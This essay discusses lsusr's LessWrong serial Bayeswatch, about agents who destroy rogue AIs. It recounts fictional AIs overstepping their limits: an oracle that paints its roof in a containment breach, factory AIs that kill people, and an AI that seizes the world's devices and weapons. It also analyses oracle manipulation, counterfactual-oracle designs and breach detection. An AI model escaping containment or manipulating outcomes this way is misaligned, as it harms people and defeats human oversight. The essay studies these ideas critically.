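# Bayeswatch: lsusr's serial about agents who hunt unaligned AIs

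## The story, its world and its characters

*Bayeswatch* is a serial of very short science-fiction stories by lsusr, a writer on the internet forum LessWrong. Its main characters, Miriam and Vi, work for Bayeswatch, an international organisation that hunts down dangerous AI systems and destroys them before they escape. In their world, the major governments cooperate to stop anyone from building the most powerful AIs, because nobody has found a general way to make them safe.

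LessWrong is a forum for essays and argument about human reasoning and the risks of AI, and it has also long published some fiction. Its index page for stories, *Fiction*, describes two main kinds. One is rationalist fiction, in which the characters solve their problems by thinking and the reader gets a fair chance to solve them first. The other is closer to hard science fiction and takes the rules of some system to their extreme conclusion. The page also includes an apology for the puns. The title *Bayeswatch* is a pun that combines *Baywatch*, the American television series about lifeguards, with Thomas Bayes, the eighteenth-century minister whose theorem for revising probabilities in the light of evidence is almost a founding principle of the forum.

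By 2021 lsusr was an established storyteller there. At the end of 2020, lsusr had published the first eleven parts of *Luna Lovegood and the Chamber of Secrets*, a serial whose heroine comes from the Harry Potter books, in about a month. lsusr's profile page lists that serial and *Bayeswatch* alongside sequences of posts on Daoism, on how to write and on Sunzi's *Methods of War*. *Bayeswatch* also contains some untranslated Chinese. In the closing credits, lsusr thanks Dov Random for help with the original idea.

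lsusr published the instalments in two periods of about five weeks each, with a three-month gap between June and September 2021. The two interludes followed on 4 April 2022, half a year after the ending. lsusr posted them in reverse story order, seven minutes apart. The whole serial takes 37 minutes to read, according to the reading times in *Fiction*.

| Instalment | Title | Published | Minutes |
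|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Jewish Space Laser | 3 May 2021 | 4 |
| 2 | Puppy Muffins | 5 May 2021 | 3 |
| 3 | A Study in Scarlet | 7 May 2021 | 2 |
| 4 | Mousetrap | 19 May 2021 | 3 |
| 5 | Hivemind | 21 May 2021 | 2 |
| 6 | Mechwarrior | 7 June 2021 | 2 |
| 6.5 | Therapy | 4 April 2022 | 1 |
| 7 | Wildfire | 8 September 2021 | 3 |
| 8 | Antimatter | 10 September 2021 | 3 |
| 9 | Zombies | 11 September 2021 | 3 |
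| 9.5 | Rest & Relaxation | 4 April 2022 | 2 |
| 10 | Spyware | 29 September 2021 | 4 |
| 11 | Parabellum | 9 October 2021 | 2 |
| 12 | The Singularity War | 10 October 2021 | 2 |
| 13 | Spaceship | 12 October 2021 | 1 |

### The ideas a reader needs

The characters talk shop and seldom stop to define anything, so a stranger to LessWrong needs a few terms in advance.

Alignment is the problem of getting an AI to pursue what its makers, or humanity as a whole, want. An unaligned AI has a goal that differs from the intended one. It can hurt people without hating them, because they are in the way or because its version of the goal involves them.

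One old safety proposal is the oracle, an AI that answers questions or makes predictions but never acts. Any act by which an AI affects the world outside its set limits is a containment breach, however harmless it looks. Vi condemns a weather-predicting oracle in Glasgow under this rule. A stricter arrangement is the AI box, which isolates the machine completely from the outside world. Its weak point is the people nearby, since an AI that can talk can try to persuade someone to let it out. In the ninth instalment, Miriam warns an air traffic controller that a rogue AI has taken over the base. She tells the controller to barricade the tower against zombies and switch off the internal radios so that the AI can't talk to anyone there.

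An em is a software imitation of a particular person. The word comes from the economist Robin Hanson, who used it to mean a scanned human brain running on a computer. The em in *Bayeswatch* instead approximates the original person from an analysis of her behaviour.

All this was more speculative in 2021 than it sounds now. OpenAI had released its language model GPT-3 in 2020, but ChatGPT was more than a year away. Most discussion of alignment was theoretical, with less technical work and far less on policy. The theory tended to be about what any sufficiently capable machine would do. lsusr instead gave each story a particular machine with its own job and its own way of failing. These machines forecast weather, design gym equipment or run a cloning business. Few are language models, and none plays a significant part until the ninth instalment.

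### Z-Day and the rule of Bayeswatch

The disaster that shaped this world is Z-Day, which Miriam describes to Vi in "Wildfire". An AI made a virus that turns people into zombies, and outbreaks began at the same time in cities from London to Shanghai. Miriam and her colleagues realized only much later that the cities all had major stock exchanges. Miriam first thought that an augmented-reality game had got out of hand. The US government assumed it was terrorism, which was understandable because no strong AI had ever gone rogue and governments doubted that anyone could build one. Bayeswatch understood what was happening and located the source. The National Guard was overwhelmed, so Bayeswatch raised a small army and sent it into New York.

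lsusr has since placed the founding of Bayeswatch after the disaster. Miriam's version is slightly different. In hers the organisation dates from "the 20s" and already exists on Z-Day, and what it lacks is power. Bayeswatch "did not yet rule the world back then", she tells Vi, which suggests that by now it more or less does.

The serial shows only scraps of how this rule works from day to day. Firms have to register their AIs. The agents' badges get them through an army cordon in China, where the colonel in command thinks his own troops could handle the problem but follows protocol and waits for Bayeswatch's assessment. Miriam can order a strike from orbit with a text message and a twenty-digit code. But when a rogue AI in the Congo basin has grown into something like a hostile state, Bayeswatch cannot deal with it alone and has to negotiate with governments, which takes time even in an emergency.

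The agents' usual weapon is the e-bomb, an explosive used mainly for its electromagnetic pulse, which burns out every computer nearby. It lets agents destroy an AI without understanding it. For bigger jobs they use battle droids, but an AI might hack them, so agents learn never to send an all-robot force. At least a tenth of any assault force has to be human. This is why Vi, who knows nothing about combat, parachutes into a forest inside an armoured walking machine. It looks the same from outside as the droids in her squad, but carries life support where they carry spare ammunition. The droids have the combat skills, and Vi is there to approve or refuse, or as her commander puts it, to "maintain alignment".

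### The people

Molly Miriam is the veteran. On Z-Day she was volunteering in New York with a group of rationalist preppers. The group prepared for artificial pandemics as well as hurricanes, and had an amateur laboratory for inventing vaccines. She says she joined mostly for the camping and the company of nerds. Her mentor was killed on one of her first missions. She smokes, seems to have clearance for every door in the building, and answers awkward questions with "I can neither confirm nor deny".

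"Mechwarrior" tells how Miriam recruited Vi. Vi left a school named the Center for Theoretical Rationality full of idealism, thinking that a mathematics degree would be the best way to help keep AIs under control. Before college she took an internship under Miriam, one of the most competitive in the world. Vi was a good student but had no money or connections, and she has never worked out why Bayeswatch chose her. The internship became one assignment after another, and she seems never to have gone to college. She has also lost respect for the profession she meant to join, having found that many alignment researchers did not understand the techniques they wrote about and were producing thinly disguised, unfalsifiable philosophy. Here lsusr seems to be complaining about the alignment writing of 2021.

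Eliza, the organisation's therapist, is software. Her name recalls ELIZA, Joseph Weizenbaum's 1960s program that imitated a psychotherapist. In *Bayeswatch 9.5* (lsusr, 2022), her consulting room hangs from wires in a vacuum so that no sound can leak out. She urges Vi to speak freely because Eliza's hard drive does not survive the session. At the end she sends off her report before overwriting herself with random data. She also sends Vi on medical leave, to a flat Vi has rented for a year without furnishing it.

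Their adversary is Sherine Fakhrizadeh, an AI researcher with a base at Natanz in Iran. She blames the Israelis for the death of her grandfather, a physicist, and Bayeswatch for the death of her father, a computer scientist. She shares her surname with Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, the Iranian nuclear scientist assassinated in November 2020, about five months before the first instalment. If lsusr means him to be the grandfather, the story takes place a generation or two from now. In "Zombies" the agents argue with Sherine over an intercom, then realise that they have been talking to her em.

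In "Hivemind", Trinity Sariah Rees, a nineteen-year-old ex-Mormon, signs up to join a collective of five people whose linked brains form one mind. She has wanted to join one since she was thirteen, and a notary makes sure that her consent is informed. Under the contract, she gives up five sixths of her personality and receives a sixth of everyone else's. But the collective has altered the interface so that data flows only towards her. It takes over her body and brain and gives up nothing of itself. In the comments, lsusr explained that the technology had once required equal sharing, so the contract took it for granted, and regulation had not kept up when the technology changed. The Trinity of the final instalment is therefore presumably the collective under her name.

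Two minor characters, Colonel Qiang and Eitan, are important at the end. Qiang, of the People's Liberation Army, is the officer behind the cordon in "Puppy Muffins" and later works for Trinity. Eitan, in Jerusalem, can use a giant space laser and owes a favour for the saving of the Levant.

### The course of the plot

The serial starts as a string of cases. Miriam and Vi investigate a Chinese factory whose AI has killed its workers; Miriam orders the strike on the Glasgow oracle; the two burn a hoard of paintings by AIs while Miriam recalls her mentor's death; Trinity joins her collective; and Vi drops into the Congo basin to hold back an army from a rogue cloning facility. Then, in "Wildfire", almost every connected device on Earth announces that Bayeswatch no longer exists and that American, Chinese and Russian automated weapons will start destroying its bases in one hour. Miriam and Vi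 escape with a briefcase from the deepest vault. "Antimatter" makes the point that only a worldwide regime could cap AI development. The agents release an unaligned AI in Juba to draw out their enemy, then fight their way into Natanz and destroy Sherine's em, though Sherine herself has already left. After Vi's enforced leave comes "Spyware", a comedy of errors about the "dead internet" theory, which holds that bots produce most of what appears online. "Parabellum" returns to the transhumanist thread that began with Trinity, and "The Singularity War" centres on the idea that AI can be held back only temporarily. In "Spaceship", Trinity prepares to launch a self-replicating spacecraft as an army closes in on headquarters.

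### How lsusr tells it

The story is told almost entirely through dialogue. The lines are short, almost all of them end in "said Vi" or "said Miriam", and a scene break can move the story to another continent. lsusr explains little, describes even less, and often withholds the fact that would tell the reader what a scene is about.

"Mechwarrior" has the harshest example. The attackers first appear as "creatures" a little over four feet tall, shown as red blobs on an infrared display. Vi's screen displays a warning that engaging them will cost lives, with a prompt to confirm. She whispers yes. The droids use flamethrowers and machine guns, and the attack takes ten seconds. The word "children" appears only in the story's next sentence. Until then the reader has the same evidence as Vi and is probably on her side. When the prompt appears again for the second wave, she says yes again.

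At the end of "Wildfire", Miriam is telling Vi how Bayeswatch sent her to the source of the Z-Day outbreak. Vi finishes the story for her, saying they went to destroy the AI, but Miriam shakes her head and pats the briefcase. The instalment stops there, and the point of the whole chapter is what the gesture implies, that Bayeswatch captured the AI and kept it. Interlude 9.5 is more explicit. Eliza talks openly of "the unaligned Z-Day AI", and Vi asks what it was doing in the basement if nobody meant to use it.

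Early on, Vi asks the questions and Miriam evades them. In the interludes, Vi is the one who can neither confirm nor deny, first about the Congo mission and then about Juba. During the conversation about Juba, she asks Eliza for a cigarette, and Eliza refuses.

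## How the story's AIs go wrong and how the agents detect it

One of lsusr's stated themes in *Bayeswatch* is that different kinds of AI need different solutions to the alignment problem, which implies that AI in 2021 had not advanced far enough for anyone to solve it. The agents have a weapon that works on anything with a circuit in it, so destroying a machine is often the easy part of their job. To work out whether and how a machine has gone wrong, they need to know what it was meant to do and how it learned to do it.

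When lsusr opened the serial with "Jewish Space Laser", language models seemed only one possible route to superintelligence, and nobody knew whether they would level off below human ability. Most of the serial's machines are therefore not language models, which makes it harder to tell them what people value. You can tell a language model in one sentence that a barbell is for lifting and that the lifter doesn't want to lose a hand. The model might still do something terrible, but probably not because it misunderstood barbells. A machine that has only seen labelled photographs has to infer what people want from those photographs.

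### Barbells with hands

"Puppy Muffins" takes place at a small Chinese factory that makes barbells and similar equipment. A police team went in and never came out. The army then surrounded the building, cut its power and internet connection, and waited for Bayeswatch. Vi can't see why anyone called Bayeswatch. The factory has registered only a low-intelligence AGI (artificial general intelligence, a machine that can take on many kinds of work), and neither the AI nor the barbells looks like a threat to civilisation.

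Soldiers storm the factory and bring out a survivor, Paul, who helped program the AI. He describes people dying around him although nobody could smell anything. Vi identifies the cause as argon, an odourless gas that can suffocate people by displacing oxygen. The mainframe that ran the assembly line also ran the fire suppression system, and somebody or something had locked the fire doors. Paul survived by barricading himself in his office and breathing out of the window. When Vi asks why the machine wanted to kill people, he suggests it was jealous.

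Miriam dismisses this and asks why a factory with such cheap labour needs an AI at all. Paul says that good designers are expensive, so the firm mostly used the AI as a generative model, a program that studies examples and produces new ones. Miriam flinches and ends the interview. She then tells the colonel that she no longer needs the AI's hard drives, which she had made the top priority before the assault in case the incident was part of something wider.

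She recognises the failure from a muffin factory she inspected when she was Vi's age. Its engineers wanted cute muffins, so they trained their AI on r/cute, a Reddit forum for pictures of adorable things. When the AI bought some puppies, the engineers were charmed and thought they might have solved alignment. But they had asked for blueberry muffins, and a puppy's head, with its dark eyes and nose, looks a lot like one, so lsusr leaves the reader to infer what the AI did with the puppies.

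At the barbell factory, the engineers gave their model photographs of people lifting weights and marked the barbell in each one. The model learned to put hands on its barbells. Army doctors are now examining bodies with no hands, a few also missing half the forearm. One body is missing its neck and shoulders, presumably because some photographs showed people squatting with the bar across their backs.

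lsusr probably had a real case in mind. In *Inceptionism* (2015), the Google engineers Alexander Mordvintsev, Christopher Olah and Mike Tyka described how they got an image-recognition network to generate pictures of dumbbells. The dumbbells came with muscular arms attached. The engineers suggested that the network might never have seen one without an arm holding it. A reader of "Puppy Muffins" remembered the example and linked to a picture, which lsusr had looked for while writing and failed to find.

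In both factories the AI has learned a concept that fits its examples but isn't the one its makers intended. Following safety rules doesn't prevent this. The muffin factory followed every regulation and was even "Three Laws Compliant", after Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, but the first of those laws forbids a robot to harm human beings, not puppies. If the barbell model had only drawn pictures, it would have been a curiosity like Google's network. But the firm also let it do some of the manufacturing, on the theory that having a body would help an AI design better products for people, and the same mainframe controlled the gas.

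Miriam diagnoses the AI from a description of its job, without reading any code, but the workers are already dead by then. Anyone who had reviewed the designs before production would presumably have noticed the hands.

### The garden and the mine

The machine in *Bayeswatch 4*, "Mousetrap", killed someone after switching itself off. Early in Miriam's career, command sent her and her mentor to a mountain compound in California that showed signs of unaligned activity. They went in person because drones then ran on human-written software, which a rogue AI could easily have hacked. The owner, an early employee of a moderately successful software start-up, seems to have built the machine himself. Miriam calls it an error-entropy minimiser and still doesn't know what the owner wanted it to do.

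lsusr doesn't define the term. Miriam does explain that explicit error-entropy functions only later became standard, and that the early builders relied on the "implicit priors" of whatever design got results quickly. A prior here is what a learning system assumes before it sees any data. A system whose assumptions suit the world can learn a lot from very little, which is presumably why Miriam calls good priors dangerous. She thinks humanity was lucky that this one didn't turn the universe into paperclips, the standard example of a machine that pursues a harmless-sounding goal without limit.

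The agents scanned the compound and detected no sound or electrical activity. In the courtyard they found a garden of what looked like 3D-printed crystals. Plants had once been part of the pattern but had since grown out of line. Miriam's photograph of the garden reminds Vi of an index card that an ex-boyfriend, a physics student, crammed with equations for an exam. The comparison suggests that such a machine might find dense order beautiful. Vi's theory is that the AI finished its assigned task and then rearranged its surroundings to suit its own taste. Afterwards it erased its source code. The agents also found the engineer's body, and Miriam thinks he died of natural causes.

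Miriam and Vi leave by the front door and set off a Claymore mine. When Vi asks why the AI wanted to kill them, Miriam says it didn't care about them. It had laid the mine to protect the garden during construction and didn't bother to disarm it once the garden was finished.

The scans were accurate, since no machine was running, but the agents had tested for the wrong thing. Better training pictures might have saved the workers at the barbell factory, but they would not have helped Miriam's mentor, who needed the machine to give some weight to anyone who might come through the door after its work was done.

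### The scarlet roof

"A Study in Scarlet" takes its title from the first Sherlock Holmes novel. The introduction to *Fiction* uses Holmes, the genius who explains everything afterwards, as an example of what rationalist fiction should avoid, but lsusr also puts the explanation afterwards in this story.

Miriam is having brunch with Vi when a caller tells her that someone has painted the roof of the Glasgow Weather Prediction Center scarlet. She disguises her voice and phones the centre, pretending to be from building management. She tells the secretary, Kelsey, that management hired contractors to paint the roof red, and asks her to check. Kelsey reports that the job is done and the paint is still wet. Miriam texts the order for a strike. Fourteen minutes later a satellite starts to leave its orbit, and 57 minutes after that it reaches the atmosphere. It releases a missile, which drops a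 small e-bomb onto the wet paint. The pulse destroys every computer in the building, the centre's backup generator and the nearest electrical substation. The blast breaks windows a block away.

Miriam puts the case to Vi as a hypothetical, having already sent the order. Vi asks a few questions about the building and reasons as follows:

1. The roof is flat and the building is the tallest around, so nobody on the ground can see the paint. Only a flying observer can, or a satellite.
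2. Painting a roof costs resources, and this paint job doesn't change the world in any useful way.
3. Human stupidity doesn't explain it, so it must be the work of a malfunctioning AI.
4. The AI is presumably the one in the building.
5. That AI is a superintelligence that should be only an oracle, so any act of will on its part is a containment breach.
6. Painting the roof is an act of will, and the agents must destroy the AI immediately.

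Miriam then asks why the AI chose to paint the roof. Vi theorizes that it wants its predictions to match reality and is trying to make them match by changing reality. Miriam objects that one roof won't control the weather. Vi replies that the AI doesn't yet understand the difference between reality and its simulations. Miriam asks why that matters, and the story ends with Vi's answer that weather is subject to the butterfly effect, in which a tiny disturbance in the atmosphere can grow until it changes the weather far away. Vi seems to mean that the AI is used to changing a small detail in a simulation and seeing different weather result, and that it has started to treat Glasgow the same way.

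lsusr has since connected this instalment with the idea that an AI can be stateless, meaning that it keeps nothing from one run to the next and works only from what it receives each time. That suggests another possible use for the paint, though Vi doesn't mention it. A weather AI presumably receives satellite images. A mark that only a satellite can see would turn up in its next batch of data, like a note to itself.

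lsusr's safeguard for Eliza, the therapist, is a memory wipe after each session. This suits a machine that is dangerous mainly because of what it has heard, but it would do little to contain one that can write on the roof.

### Oracles that make their own forecasts true

Vi's theory exaggerates a real worry about oracles. An oracle trained only for accuracy can do well by describing the world correctly or by pushing the world towards its description. It doesn't need paint to do the second, because people act on what it tells them. Suppose it forecasts that a bank will fail. Depositors read the forecast and withdraw their money, and the bank fails. If it had forecast that the bank would survive, they might have left their money there, and that forecast would have been right too. Rewarding only accuracy gives the oracle no reason to prefer the forecast that lets the bank survive.

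Stuart Armstrong and Xavier O'Rorke proposed two designs to deal with manipulative answers in *Good and Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (2017). One is the counterfactual oracle. Now and then, at random, a mechanism hides the oracle's answer from everyone, waits to see what happens and scores the answer against the outcome. The oracle earns a reward only on those occasions. In symbols, the reward is

R = H × S(a, y)

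where *a* is the answer, *y* is the outcome, *S* is the score for accuracy, and *H* is 1 if the mechanism hides the answer and 0 if people read it. An answer that people read earns nothing, whatever effect it has on them. The oracle therefore does best by answering as if nobody will ever read it. Asked about the bank, it predicts what depositors will do if they see no forecast.

The other design, the low-bandwidth oracle, can only choose from a short list of answers, which leaves it little room to manipulate the reader. Bayeswatch deals with the same danger more crudely, by throwing away miracle cures because they might help an AI escape its box. Vi complains to Eliza about having to do this.

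Glasgow is an odd setting for this problem because people can't do much to the weather after hearing the forecast, so a weather oracle has unusually little chance of fulfilling its predictions just by announcing them. lsusr has to let the machine act in some other way, which also defeats the counterfactual design. If a red roof changes the weather, it does so whether or not anyone reads the forecast, so the machine would still benefit from the paint on days when its answer is hidden. Armstrong and O'Rorke's scheme removes the motive to influence people through answers, but it assumes that the oracle can affect the world only by answering. Vi's rule, which treats any act of will as a breach, is a way to enforce that assumption.

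### How much does the paint prove?

Readers found several holes in Vi's reasoning. One pointed out that red might have been the cheapest colour of rust-resistant paint, or that somebody might have wanted aircraft to see the roof above low-lying fog. The second suggestion is especially awkward for Vi because she treats visibility from above as a sign that the paint has no human purpose, when people have an obvious reason to make the tallest building around visible to aircraft. Aviation rules often require owners to mark tall structures in red or orange for this reason.

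The same reader noted that an AI exploiting chaos has no reason to act near its own building, since a small disturbance anywhere would do. That weakens the case that this AI was responsible, even if some AI was. The motive is also a problem. To choose a disturbance that would produce next week's predicted rain, the AI would have to calculate how a coat of paint affects the atmosphere, which is far harder than ordinary forecasting. An AI that could do this would have few forecasting errors left to correct. Vi can answer that the machine is confused and the paint won't work, but then her case for urgency depends on what it might do once it is less confused.

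Another reader suggested that a second AI was the culprit: a finance bot that bets on the weather might have painted the roof so that Bayeswatch would destroy a source of information the bot's competitors rely on. Someone else liked the idea but wondered where the finance bot would have got such a motive. Even without the finance bot, anyone who knows how Bayeswatch's agents reason, human or machine, can use red paint to get a building bombed.

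The reader who suggested rust-resistant paint didn't conclude that the agents were wrong to strike, only that it depends on their priors and on what they stand to lose. A calculation with invented numbers shows how. Suppose that on a given day the chance that this oracle has broken containment is 1 in 10,000, and that a newly painted red roof is ten times likelier if it has than if it hasn't. Bayes' theorem multiplies the prior odds by ten:

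(1 / 9,999) × 10 ≈ 1 / 1,000

After hearing about the paint, the agents should put the chance of a breach at about 1 in 1,000. Call this probability *p*. Let *M* be the harm done by a breach that they miss, and *F* the harm done by bombing a harmless weather centre. A strike is worth it if

p × M > (1 − p) × F

which at these odds means that a missed breach must be about 1,000 times worse than a false alarm. The result depends heavily on how much likelier the paint is under a breach. By ruling out human stupidity, Vi is in effect claiming that the factor is far higher than ten.

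| How much likelier the paint is under a breach | Chance of a breach, given the paint | How much worse a missed breach must be |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | about 1 in 1,000 | about 1,000 times |
| 100 times | about 1 in 100 | about 100 times |
| 1,000 times | about 1 in 11 | about 10 times |
| 10,000 times | about 1 in 2 | about equal |

One reader suggested that the agents would move down the table if only AI systems maintained the building and satellite images showed no other newly red roof in the city. Those facts would make the innocent explanations look much weaker.

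Miriam's telephone call doesn't do this. It confirms that the roof is red, so she isn't bombing Glasgow over a hoax, and the wet paint shows that the work is recent. But she would find wet red paint under either explanation. She needed to know who had ordered the painting and why, but she posed as the building management and supplied an innocent story herself, which gave Kelsey no reason to add anything. Perhaps Miriam lied because the AI might be listening to the centre's telephones, and an open question could have warned it.

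If a missed breach could end civilisation, a factor of 1,000 is easy to reach, and Miriam can defend the strike even on the top row of the table. But the same argument would justify bombing on much weaker evidence than paint, and on that row she would destroy about 1,000 harmless oracles for every dangerous one. The calculation also leaves out every option between bombing and doing nothing. At the barbell factory, the army cut the power and the internet connection and waited for someone to take a look. That may be too risky with a superintelligence, but the bomb takes more than 71 minutes to reach Glasgow, and nobody in the story uses that time to find out who hired the painters.

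The dead internet theory, the premise of "Spyware", would make this kind of detection even harder. Vi's argument in Glasgow works, as far as it does, because roofs are rarely painted when no human has a reason to paint them. If bots produce most online content, behaviour that no human would bother with is common online, and most of it comes from machines doing what their owners asked. An odd act online is then almost as likely without a breach as with one, so the factor in the first column of the table falls towards one.

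## What it costs to suppress AI

*Bayeswatch* is based on the premise that humanity can solve the alignment problem only if the major governments work together to stop anyone from creating the most powerful AIs. In 2021, lsusr did not want them to do this, because lsusr thought the singularity, the point at which AI starts to improve itself at a runaway pace, was still too distant for the benefits of regulation to outweigh the downsides. The stories were a way to draw attention to those downsides.

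From the day a government bans strong AI, it gives up whatever the machines would have produced and has to pay for enforcement, but it gains little until somebody can build a machine worth banning. If it starts decades early, its enforcers may be corrupt or exhausted by the time it needs them.

The serial can't show that 2021 was too early to suppress AI, since in its world rogue AIs appear all the time and one has already attacked cities across the globe. The case for suppression is strongest in a world like that, and lsusr describes the downsides of suppression there.

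### Why the rule has to be global

lsusr wrote "Antimatter" mostly to argue that a cap on AI has to be global, and "Mechwarrior" had already supplied a good example. The cloning facility at Yamongala served Bangui, the capital of the Central African Republic, but its owners put it in the Democratic Republic of the Congo "for legal reasons". Presumably the law was laxer there. A ban in one country mostly moves the laboratory to another, and an AI that escapes from the second country is just as dangerous to the first.

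A worldwide ban would close that gap, but it wouldn't make people who build AI in secret easier to find. The cloners were secretive and mostly self-sufficient, so Bayeswatch noticed their AI only after it had grown too strong for the organisation to handle alone. The barbell factory, by contrast, had registered its AI. Harsher enforcement gives people like the cloners more reason to hide.

Miriam goes further at the start of "Wildfire" and argues that the existence of Bayeswatch makes a catastrophe more likely. She compares the world to a forest where every small fire is put out, so dead wood piles up until any spark sets off a huge one. She doesn't explain what the dead wood is. It could be unused computing power, available to the first AI that slips past the ban, or the inexperience of governments that have always left the problem to Bayeswatch. The takeover of the world's devices and weapons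 follows in the next lines.

The comparison only works if small fires stay small. Foresters can let some fires burn because they know roughly where the fires will stop, but nobody in *Bayeswatch* knows that about a rogue AI. Still, an agency that judges itself by how many AIs it has destroyed could miss the effect Miriam describes, because its record would look excellent until it failed.

### Yamongala, Juba and Natanz

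Vi's orders at Yamongala are to keep "biological agents" from escaping containment. These are cloned children armed with AK-47s, though the term suggests germs, and the droids kill them. Vi's commander expects psychological warfare, and she has trained for it. In the interlude "Therapy", Eliza mentions the psychological weapon that the cloners deployed, probably meaning the children, since most soldiers would hesitate to shoot them. Vi doesn't hesitate, because she can't tell from her display that they are children. Bayeswatch sent a human along to keep the droids' decisions humane, but the display it gave her showed less than she would have seen with her own eyes.

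Eliza thinks Vi is too young to cope with what happened. Vi answers that she can neither confirm nor deny "who was too young for Bangui", which is a horrible joke if she means the clones. She asks Eliza to tell her in writing where and why she suffered this trauma, so she can avoid it in future. Eliza evidently can't, and without a reason on file she can't order medical leave either, so she certifies Vi as mentally stable and congratulates her on her promotion. The secrecy that protects the mission from outsiders also stops Bayeswatch from dealing with the harm it did to Vi.

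Vi later defends the killings by saying that the children would have broken quarantine or shot her. Given her position, she may be right. Juba is much harder to defend, because the agents created the danger themselves and the victims were civilians.

By one reader's account, Miriam and Vi could risk releasing the Z-Day AI because Bayeswatch already knew how to counter it. Its return would attract the new enemy's attention, and a neutrino beacon would then reveal the enemy's position. On this reading the release was a calculated risk, but nobody asked the people of Juba, who bore it. Vi leaves Juba out of her report, so Bayeswatch's analysts have to work it out for themselves.

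Vi used Juba to protect Bayeswatch, and she tells Eliza that the organisation would no longer exist without what happened there. She is probably right about that too. Eliza objects that Bayeswatch is supposed to protect places like Juba by preventing exactly this sort of release.

In "Zombies", the trail leads to Natanz. Vi takes a taxi to the fortress, leaves her electronics with Miriam and steps over the road spikes in full view of a guard so that the soldiers will arrest her. They search her for explosives and drive her into the tunnels, where a puzzled officer asks if she has heatstroke. She replies that she is breaking in. She has been counting seconds throughout. The soldiers are already infected with the Z-Day virus, and a chemical signal makes the officer and two guards collapse. Vi frees herself, takes a pistol and shoots all three in the head.

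Miriam tells the control tower that a rogue AI released the virus. One reader suspected that Vi had brought the virus in herself and that Miriam was blaming the AI. After going back to read "Antimatter", which they had skipped, the same reader decided that the agents were fighting the AI they had released in Juba. Vi's counting suggests that she knew the timetable in advance, which fits the first theory a little better, but under either theory the agents caused the infection.

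Miriam also tells the tower that she has a cure. She may be bluffing to get permission to land, but if she isn't, she and Vi spend the rest of the raid shooting people they could have treated. Another reader wondered whether Vi could have walked around some of the soldiers and left them for later. lsusr compares the shooting to a video game played with cheats on, and Vi's hardest task is keeping her balance on the wet floor.

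### The argument over the intercom

As the agents close in on the servers, Sherine's em tries to negotiate. The em and the agents mostly trade accusations, so some of the steps below are implied. Vi's case goes roughly like this:

1. An unaligned AI could destroy all life in our future lightcone, meaning everywhere that anything starting from Earth could ever reach.
2. Nobody has a general way to make the strongest AIs safe.
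3. One escape could be enough, so somebody has to prevent all of them.
4. Only Bayeswatch can do it.
5. Bayeswatch must therefore survive, and its agents may do whatever that requires.

Sherine's case, as her em puts it, is this:

1. Bayeswatch is a textbook case of regulatory capture, which is what happens when a regulator comes to serve private interests in place of the public.
2. It assassinates people for their research and denies responsibility.
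3. It released a rogue AI in Juba, so it breaks the rule that it kills others for breaking.
4. Nobody can restrain it, so it threatens the freedom of everyone on Earth.
5. Its opponents are therefore entitled to destroy it.

Most of these claims are compatible. AI can be a threat to all life while the people fighting it are a threat to freedom, and Vi never really answers the second charge. Her last step doesn't follow, though. A terrible danger is a good reason to have someone on guard, but not to let the guard do anything, especially when some of what the guard does makes the danger worse.

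Sherine's last step is no better. Bayeswatch treats her as the enemy behind the takeover in "Wildfire". If that is correct, she tried to set people free by using stolen weapons to threaten anyone who resisted and summoning the world's leaders to New York for instructions. With thirty seconds left on the e-bomb's timer, her em recites a passage praising righteous government from the Gathas, the oldest Zoroastrian hymns. She seems to object to the existing world government more than to world government in general.

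Sherine's charge that private interests have captured Bayeswatch is the weakest part of her case. A reader asked how this was supposed to have happened. Bayeswatch would need some channel for raising money or taking advice, and private interests would have to use it quietly, over years of backroom deals, to turn the organisation towards a small group's benefit while its leaders lost sight of the public good. The reader thought that if Sherine was right, lsusr had yet to establish these details. The instalments around this argument don't show anyone buying such influence. They show an agency that answers to hardly anyone, which is a serious problem that doesn't require a conspiracy.

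The same reader suggested that both sides might be villains fighting over turf, since neither defers to courts, juries, voters or treaties. The reader pointed out that many societies separate the people who pass judgement from the people who carry it out. Miriam did both when she ordered the strike on Glasgow. Bayeswatch isn't quite outside the law, because it had to negotiate with governments before it could attack Yamongala. But it negotiated because it lacked strength, and it needed nobody's permission in Juba.

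The need for secrecy and speed would not be enough for Vi to justify skipping the courts. A panel of judges could meet in secret, and an assassination that takes weeks to plan leaves time for a hearing. An independent review might have approved Yamongala, but it is hard to imagine one approving Juba.

### What Vi is saving the world for

Back in therapy, Vi agrees with much of what Sherine said. Vi got into software when the internet was a libertarian utopia, and now she uses violence to stop nerds from advancing technology. In the second interlude, she says desk staff never have to look an engineer in the eye while destroying his life's work, put miracle cures in the medical waste, or booby-trap scientists' cars. Eliza points out that Vi has never assassinated a scientist. When Vi mentions Sherine's father and asks whether Eliza denies that Bayeswatch killed him, Eliza doesn't answer.

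The lost cures may be the largest cost on this list, though they get only one line. A more lawful Bayeswatch could stop rigging cars and shooting sick soldiers, but any regime that blocks the strongest AIs also blocks what those AIs would have invented. Nobody would mourn the patients as victims of AI policy, since few of them would know that a cure had ever existed. The serial describes violence more vividly, which overstates its case against a slowdown where the violence is avoidable and perhaps understates it where the loss is invisible.

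Eliza offers Vi an honourable discharge. Vi refuses because "someone has to save the world". Eliza asks what for, and what Vi would tell an aligned superintelligence to do. Vi says that if she had one, she wouldn't be working for Bayeswatch. She dismisses abstract morality as self-indulgence for philosophers and asks to get back to work.

David Udell, a LessWrong commenter, thought she was making a mistake he associated with the economist Robin Hanson. She assumes that someone serious about protecting something shouldn't waste time thinking about their goals. Udell quoted an old blog post by a colleague of Hanson's, who had asked Hanson what he would do with unlimited power. Hanson said he would be careful and ask for advice, but wouldn't say what advice he would give himself. The colleague complained that people who never picture a future they want ask too little of it, and can't see why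 a genie would be useful because they haven't admitted to having any wishes.

Vi could argue that almost any good future needs people to be alive in it, and that firefighters don't have to settle what a house is for before they save it. That defence works as long as saving the world requires little sacrifice. Once she is destroying medicines, she has to weigh a small reduction in extinction risk against the lives those medicines would have saved, and she can't do that without some view of what makes the future valuable. She would also need such a view to know when to stop. If the purpose of suppression is to hold out until somebody can build an aligned AI, somebody has to decide what that AI should do.

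### How Vi becomes the hivemind

Trinity's surgery in "Hivemind" tests Sherine's ideal of freedom on one person, though lsusr has said that the instalment almost belongs in a different story. Trinity insists that she can do what she likes with her body and mind. Her recruiter from the collective complains that the government is prejudiced against transhumans, people who use technology to go beyond ordinary human limits. The state lets her join and requires only paperwork, and the collective then steals her body. Elsewhere in the serial, governments back a global force against rogue AIs, but here the only safeguard is a notary who doesn't know what the machine can do.

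One reader proposed that a rogue AI was controlling the collective. lsusr declined to comment, with a smiley face and a robot.

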